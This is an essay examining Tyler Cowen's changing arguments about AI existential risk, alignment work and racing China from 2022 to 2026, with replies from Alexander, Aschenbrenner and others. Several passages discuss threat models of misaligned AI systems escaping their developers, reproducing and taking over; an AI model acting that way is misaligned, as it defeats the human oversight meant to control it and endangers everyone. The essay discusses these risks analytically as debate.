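Cowen began his answer to Patel by agreeing with effective altruists that existential risk "matters much more than almost anyone thinks", though he thought they overvalued it a bit. He disagreed with them mainly about what to do. He thought most useful measures were close to a familiar list that includes raising GDP and supporting science, though he also favoured a programme to protect the Earth from asteroids. The philosopher Agnes Callard had similarly thought that *Stubborn Attachments* starts from a radical premise about the future and ends by recommending roughly what people already do. Cowen protested that he was more radical than she realized, since he wanted governments to spend much less on the old and much more on the young.

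In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh examined why markets and governments are likely to spend too little on reducing extinction risk. Much of the benefit goes to future generations and other countries, so nobody has enough reason to pay for it. A richer society can better afford protection but will not necessarily buy it. Asteroids, which Cowen himself treated as an exception, are an example, because growth alone does not deflect them.

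Cowen argued that if AGI, a term he did not define, is dangerous, the developer with the worst procedures will cause the disaster. He thought regulators could not control such a developer well. He also thought teaching alignment at the leading technology companies would not help, because the people who most needed the lesson would not be among those taught. He compared the problem to handling pandemic materials: "It's the sloppiest people you've got to worry about". He concluded that effective altruists' ability to limit the risk "might basically be zero".

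Patel replied that the leading companies at the time, such as OpenAI, perhaps cared more about alignment than others did. Cowen said it would not matter, because "more screwed up successors" would arrive ten years later and cause the same disaster. He was reasoning from a view he rejected ("if that view is the correct one, and I don't think it is"), but he did not explain why he rejected it. His argument about careless developers does not provide a reason, because it concerns whether anyone could prevent a disaster rather than how likely one is.

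He was probably right that careless developers would catch up. At the pace found in the image-recognition study that Cotra relied on, the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 220 in ten years. Many other developers could then train a system that only the richest company can train today, and regulators would have to watch more than a handful of firms.

Safety work at the leading firms could still reduce the overall risk, even if a careless developer follows them. If the careful developer's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless successor's has a 50 percent chance, humanity has a 40 percent chance of surviving both (0.8 × 0.5). Making the careful developer's system perfectly safe raises this to 50 percent. The careful developer's work makes almost no difference only if the careless one is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

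A careful developer may also be able to protect everyone else. In Bostrom's fast scenario, the first superintelligent system could gain such a large lead that the outcome depends on how competent its makers were, and careless developers who came later could do no harm. Cowen assumed a slower and more competitive world, in which no lead lasts. Even then, safe systems might help people find security flaws or design vaccines before dangerous systems arrive. Whether this would be enough depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend, which Cowen did not discuss.

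### What ten years would be worth

Even if careful firms can only delay a disaster, ten more years of life for eight billion people are worth a great deal by Cowen's own standard, which does not discount future well-being. The delay also gives researchers more time to find a reliable safety method that even careless developers would use. If they have a 5 percent chance of finding one each year, they have about a 40 percent chance of finding one within ten years. A delay is worth little only if researchers learn almost nothing during it or if nobody adopts what they learn.

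Careless people do adopt safety methods that are easy to adopt or useful to them. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with human feedback, a technique that alignment researchers had helped to develop, and other companies copied it because it made chatbots more helpful. New Savanna's blogger, who also sees little risk of AI wiping out humanity, made a related point about interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. People have good reason to want that knowledge whether or not they fear extinction. Cowen's argument is strongest for methods that make a system slower or less capable, because a developer in a hurry will leave them out unless somebody enforces their use.

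Another problem is that the argument, if it applies to nuclear weapons, implies that work on nuclear safety also achieves little. Cowen expects a catastrophic war sooner or later, so on his view such work only delays disaster. Yet he told Patel he was all for making nuclear weapons safer, and told Wiblin that improving warning systems was humanity's best chance. He also praised the international cooperation that dealt with possible loose weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed. The least careful nuclear state may not adopt American safeguards, but they are still worth having because a false alarm in a careful state could also start a war.

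The same is true of his comparison with pandemic materials. A leak from the worst laboratory may be the most likely danger, but other laboratories still need their precautions. Cowen could answer that people understand warning systems and laboratory seals, whereas in 2022 nobody knew how to align a highly capable AI. That is a better objection to alignment work than the one about careless developers. It gives a reason to doubt that the research will succeed, and perhaps to do more of it, but it doesn't show that success would be useless.

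### The St Andrews talk

Cowen returned to the subject in an online talk at St Andrews on 15 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, though he did not mention ChatGPT in his prepared remarks. The university's notice, CEPPA's *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism* (2022), advertised a discussion of how important existential risk is compared with growth. Cowen praised effective altruists for attracting more talented young people than any other movement he knew, and for making people rethink traditional charity, which he called a "train wreck". He was "110%" behind their work on malaria and pandemics.

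Cowen thought effective altruists gave existential risk too central a place. He said he was at least fifty times as worried about nuclear war as some effective altruists who were more worried about AGI. That comparison does not show how likely he thought an AI catastrophe was. He then asked what anyone should do to prevent a nuclear war over Ukraine or Taiwan, and admitted that neither he nor the movement had anything special to contribute. He still ranked nuclear war first, although he had treated the lack of good remedies for AGI as a reason to give AGI less attention.

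He also repeated the careless-developer argument with a number. In the passages that New Savanna reprinted, he supposed that alignment worked in 97 percent of cases, which he considered far better than anyone expected. The remaining 3 percent could still reproduce and take over. If one failure is fatal and failures are independent, the chance of surviving ten such systems is 0.97^10, or 74 percent, and the chance of surviving a hundred is about 5 percent. The odds are much better if the many safe systems can contain the few dangerous ones. The calculation overstates the danger if most systems are copies of a few models, because copies tend to fail or succeed together.

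Cowen went further than he had with Patel and said he suspected that people who obsess over alignment had made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about how it could do terrible things. He gave no example, but OpenAI is a plausible one. Its founders started it partly because they worried about AI risk, and it then sped up the race to build more capable systems. By Cowen's reasoning, though, somebody else would have done the same a few years later.

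His main recommendation, which was new, was that the United States go "full steam ahead on AI". He could "see the case" for stopping AI if someone had a magic wand, but he thought nobody could stop it everywhere. The choice, in his view, was whether the United States or China came first, and he wanted the United States to win. He used this argument again after 2023. In 2018, he had been less sure that the United States should lead. When Wiblin asked about dangerous new technologies, Cowen mentioned cyber weapons and said, "I'm not even sure we always want the United States to be ahead."

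Cowen's argument for racing China fits poorly with his argument about careless developers. If humanity's fate depends on the least safe system, an American victory only determines who builds the first dangerous system, and a worse one will follow from somewhere else. Winning matters much more if AI brings power without catastrophe, as Cowen seems to have expected. But then he needed to argue that catastrophe was unlikely, and he told his audience he would not debate that.

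## How his position changed after 2023

Between February 2022 and March 2023 Cowen came to see AI as much more important, but his view of its danger hardly changed. In 2022 he would not take any form of technological progress for granted. In March 2023 he called AI "a truly major, transformational technological advance" and told Americans that almost none of them were prepared for it. He still thought that people who expected a catastrophe were fooling themselves. His doubts were now about whether anyone could know what powerful AI would do, rather than whether anyone could know if it would arrive.

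### The essay of March 2023

Cowen published the essay on Marginal Revolution on 27 March 2023. The Free Press, an online publication, reprinted it that spring. In the same week, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned against scaling up AI before its makers knew whether they could control it.

Cowen wrote that two conditions had shaped the life of nearly every living American. The United States had dominated much of the world, which kept Americans fairly safe, and no truly radical technology had arrived. He thought AI would now bring radical technological change, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance. The essay fits his older work better than it fits the post of February 2022, since he had said in 2011 that the great stagnation would end one day.

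Cowen compared AI with the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody at the time foresaw any of this, and he thought anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press. He concluded that the right response to forecasts of doom from AGI (which the reprint explains as AI indistinguishable from human intelligence) was "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He considered an existential catastrophe "a distant possibility", like every other future people try to imagine.

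Cowen also explained the pessimism psychologically. He argued that because destroying is easier than creating, it is easier to tell a story in which everything ends than one in which a complicated society holds together, so people who keep discussing the far future make themselves pessimistic. He may be right about how some people developed their fears. But if destruction is easier, that is also a reason to fear any technology that gives more people great power, as he had told Fridman when they discussed cheap weapons.

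Cowen began his case for going ahead with AI by anticipating the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground was not an option because the long calm was ending anyway. If Americans held back, he argued, they would suffer the upheaval without gaining anything from it. If they went ahead, AI might help with other existential risks and prolong American dominance. He saw no reason to wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and no hope of an international agreement when governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization.

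Cowen had recommended the same course at St Andrews three months earlier. There he had suspected the keenest supporters of alignment research of making AI riskier, but in the essay he supported "constructive work" on alignment and mentioned that he had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures. He did not explain how this work could help if a careless developer always catches up.

The hope that AI will reduce other dangers can be quantified. Cowen's forecast of a catastrophic war fits a yearly risk of about 0.37 percent, which adds up to 17 percent over fifty years. If AI halved the yearly risk, the fifty-year figure would drop to about 9 percent. Humanity would then be safer with AI if AI's own chance of causing a catastrophe in that time were below about 9 percent, assuming a war and an AI catastrophe are equally bad. The halving is hypothetical, and AI might make war more likely instead.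 But anyone who justifies the plunge this way needs an estimate of the risk from AI, which Cowen refused to give.

### Alexander's and Aschenbrenner's replies

Scott Alexander replied with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, in which he accused Cowen of arguing that because nobody can predict anything about the situation, it will be fine. Alexander also thought humanity was more likely than not to survive, putting the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, but he objected to inferring safety from uncertainty. He had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried out three.

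Perhaps Cowen meant that major inventions have never killed everyone, so AI probably won't either. Alexander countered that, by his count, a more intelligent species had arisen about a dozen times among the ancestors of modern humans and had wiped out its predecessor each time. That history is less certain than he made it sound, since nobody knows what killed most of those species. But he used it only to show that the answer depends on which precedents one picks, and Cowen had not defended his choice.

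Or perhaps Cowen meant that catastrophe is one of many possibilities. Alexander imagined a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, but listing more possibilities does not make them less likely to kill everyone. Cowen's remark that all specific scenarios are unlikely comes close to this mistake. If a bridge has twenty independent faults, each with a 1 percent chance of bringing it down, every specific collapse is unlikely, but the bridge has an 18 percent chance of falling.

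The remaining version of the argument was that a danger nobody can prove should be treated as zero. Alexander recalled that early in the coronavirus pandemic, some doctors said there was "no evidence" of spread between people before anyone had looked for it.

Alexander's own rule is not much better. It says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. But if the possible outcomes are extinction, survival under the rule of machines and survival in freedom, treating them as equally likely gives extinction one chance in three. Alexander's best question was what Cowen meant by "distant possibility". The phrase might mean 33 percent, 1 percent, or the 5 to 10 percent that Alexander cited as the median answer in a survey of AI researchers.

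Cowen's answer about Knightian uncertainty did not settle that. Aschenbrenner relayed a second complaint from Cowen in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, that neither Alexander nor Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had also replied to the essay, had reasoned from history or dealt with China. Alexander's post contains nothing about China, which is a serious gap in any argument for slowing down. But Chinese competition affects what Americans should do about a danger, not whether the danger is real.

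Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference and would later work on alignment at OpenAI, tried to meet both demands. He agreed that AI would be transformative, that the good would probably outweigh the bad, that the United States had to beat China, and that a six-month pause would accomplish little. But he argued that AGI would be the most powerful weapon ever made, and that a country building such a weapon needs reliable command over it. He cited a Cold War incident in which stray geese nearly set off a nuclear alert, and said researchers had no convincing plan for controlling systems more capable than themselves. Cowen was in a poor position to dismiss this argument, since he had complained in February 2022 that intellectuals neglected nuclear false alarms.

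Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 percent over the next twenty years. The rough calculation above would justify going ahead at that risk, but not at Alexander's 33 percent. Aschenbrenner wanted billion-dollar alignment projects and wanted AI companies to let independent auditors test their most powerful models. If the auditors found that a model could, for instance, build bioweapons, the company would not release it until it passed safety checks. Cowen could have accepted all of this without giving up the race with China.

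Aschenbrenner also wrote "I've heard that before" of the claim that nobody can foresee the danger, and pointed out that Cowen had previously been wrong about prediction. When Holden Karnofsky said in 2022 that AGI could come soon, Cowen answered that such forecasts made his head hurt. Other people had foreseen the progress, and some had bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia because they expected it. Many of those who foresaw it were worried about control, including the builders of GPT-3 who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety.

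This is good evidence against Cowen's agnosticism about what AI will be able to do, at least a few years ahead, but weaker evidence about catastrophe. Someone who forecasts a model's abilities well may be no better than anyone else at forecasting whether people will keep control of it, and in 2023 nobody had a track record of forecasting control. People who found AI companies are also likely to have believed from the start that the technology would be extremely powerful, for good or ill.

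### A formal model and a "non-zero" chance

In May 2023, on the economist Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk, Cowen asked people worried about AI risk for a more convincing case. He complained that people had discussed the danger seriously for some twenty years without producing a formal model of how AI would end the world. Epidemiologists and climate scientists have formal models of the risks they study, and others can check those models against data.

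It is reasonable for an economist to want a model, because it would force the worriers to state which assumptions matter most, and critics could attack those one at a time. But a model cannot provide a probability that nobody has measured. In Chad Jones's model of growth and extinction, the user has to enter the yearly risk δ. Cowen's own forecast of nuclear war has the same weakness, since he named a Poisson process but had no data to estimate its rate.

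The request is also hard to reconcile with the essay he had published seven weeks earlier. In it, he mocked a "nine-part argument" built on concepts from LessWrong and warned that the more people argue about such futures, the more they deceive themselves. If nobody can foresee the results of a radical technology, no model of those results should persuade him, even if its mathematics is good.

In a November 2023 column, he returned to the odds and discussed the claim that the probability of doom is "non-zero". Hardly anyone disputes that claim, because it is true whether the chance is one in a billion or one in three. More importantly, he was optimistic about alignment. In February 2022 he had given no reason to think that a very capable machine would be safe, but now his reason was that its makers would probably get it to do what they intended.

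That is a better argument than agnosticism, because evidence can count for or against it. It is also the kind of forecast about how AI will turn out that he had said nobody could make, and it doesn't refute his own point at St Andrews that a small share of misaligned systems could be enough for a takeover.

### AGI without explosive growth

In a January 2025 interview with Cowen, Dwarkesh Patel argued that billions of capable AI workers might make the economy grow many times faster. Cowen did not expect explosive growth, because slow-changing sectors such as government, health care and education make up about half of the American economy.

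Simple arithmetic supports this argument. If half the economy grows at 1 percent a year regardless of AI, the other half must grow at 19 percent to bring the total to 10 percent. Total growth of 10 percent would also be hard to sustain, because people spend a smaller share of their income on the fast-growing half's goods as those goods get cheaper. Once the fast-growing part has shrunk to a quarter of the economy, growth of 19 percent there yields only 5.5 percent overall.

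Cowen's estimate is far below even that. He expects "human bottlenecks" to hold the gain to about half a percentage point, raising annual growth from roughly 2 percent to 2.5 percent, according to the description of one of his keynotes that New Savanna reposted as *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). The country would be about 16 percent richer after thirty years than it would otherwise have been, and about 80 percent richer after 120 years. That is an enormous benefit by the standard of *Stubborn Attachments*, though smaller than the comparison with fire suggests if taken literally.

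The argument's weak point is its assumption that the slow sectors will stay slow. Patients and students may bypass hospitals and schools once a machine can treat or teach them better, much as Cowen expected parents to bypass limits on genetic engineering.

Even if Cowen is right that bottlenecks will slow growth from AI, they give little protection against catastrophe. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a better way of making diagnoses, but someone using AI to design a pathogen would not have to wait for institutions to adopt it, and neither would an AI system that escaped its developers. Research on AI itself may also speed up long before the wider economy does, and an intelligence explosion depends on that research.

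When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that it was AGI. He used an informal definition, saying that he knew AGI when he saw it, and told readers to ask the model lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He did not expect the arrival of AGI to be much of a social event. o3 could answer hard questions in many fields, but it was not yet AGI by the more usual definition because it could not do most office jobs from start to finish.

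Cowen's definition of AGI was loose enough that he could consistently say AGI had arrived and also say, in The Free Press in August 2025, that superintelligence was not near. Sixteen months later, no AI meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers nearly all fields. In some fields, though, AI has advanced much faster than Cowen's forecast would suggest. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quoted the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who believes that the Singularity, the runaway change that an intelligence explosion would bring, has begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher, but he does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Tabarrok shared this on Marginal Revolution in September 2026, and it should not be taken as Cowen's opinion.

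In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the change to AI helping with the research. In Bostrom's terms, O, the effort going into improving the system, has started to rise with the system's intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many people revised their forecasts in response, and that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. If Patel is right, Cowen was wrong in August 2025, since most people would call five years near.

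### Jobs, markets and a pause in 2026

Most of what Cowen said about AI in 2026 concerned its effects on work, scholarship and character. In March he announced a monograph on the "pending AI revolution" and the rise and decline of marginalism, the style of economics his blog is named after. A blogger who read its last chapter wrote in *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) that Cowen lamented that economists' old intuitions no longer seemed to work. Fortune (2026) reported that he told a New York conference in May that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs. He thought lawyers, consultants and financiers had more to fear than truck drivers. In 2013 he had expected people who worked well with machines to pull ahead of everyone else, and many of the people he now considered most exposed had been winners until then. In *AI is about to expose you*, posted on 1 December,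 Cowen (2026) argued that how people use AI reveals who is lazy and who is curious.

He has also challenged people who fear an existential catastrophe to bet on a fall in the stock market. If they object that they do not want to gamble, he replies that the bet is a hedge for someone with their beliefs.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that when people worried about AI safety gave him investment advice, it was mostly to buy. They expect AI to become extremely powerful and think this carries a real chance of extinction. An investor can profit from the first belief, and the advice to buy Nvidia had paid off well. Yglesias added that the opposite view, in financial terms, is that AI is a bubble, which optimists like Cowen don't believe either.

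A hedge is supposed to pay out when things go badly, but no investment pays out after extinction. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years has a reason to save a little less, since each year adds about a 1 percent chance that the savings will be useless. But that person may also expect AI companies to make a fortune if extinction doesn't happen, so betting against them would be foolish. The bet Cowen proposes makes sense for people who expect smaller disasters first, or who think other investors will get scared early enough to leave time to spend the winnings. It cannot show whether he or the worriers are right about extinction, because both expect AI to be powerful.

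Cowen takes the financial danger from AI seriously, but he does not think a crash would stop the technology. In January 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen on Kevin Warsh, precious metals as meme stocks* (2026), he wanted the Federal Reserve to concentrate on the risk that AI poses to financial markets. In August, he wrote in The Free Press that a friend had asked him what could stop AI or slow it significantly, and he had answered "Not much". The hedge fund Situational Awareness, which Aschenbrenner founded after leaving OpenAI, had just lost $35 billion in two weeks, but Cowen was not particularly worried. Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst, and he thought AI would keep advancing even if one or more of the big companies went bankrupt.

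Cowen saw "a clear path for further progress", a very different view from the one in his February 2022 post. He was no longer agnostic about whether AI would advance. If he was still agnostic about the consequences, then he was confident that a technology was coming whose effects he thought nobody could foresee, which most people would find more alarming than his 2022 position.

His examples support the claim about crashes, but they are little evidence about a deliberate halt, since no government tried to stop the internet when the bubble burst. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training with human feedback, called for such a halt in November 2026. He told Patel that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and he wanted a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. Cowen had argued in 2023 that governments which cannot revive the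 World Trade Organization will not agree to restrain AI, and this is also a strong objection to relying on a treaty for Christiano's pause. But governments sometimes cooperate when they are frightened enough, as Cowen acknowledged when he praised the work on loose Soviet weapons. The prospects for a pause therefore depend partly on how many governments come to share Christiano's estimate of the danger.
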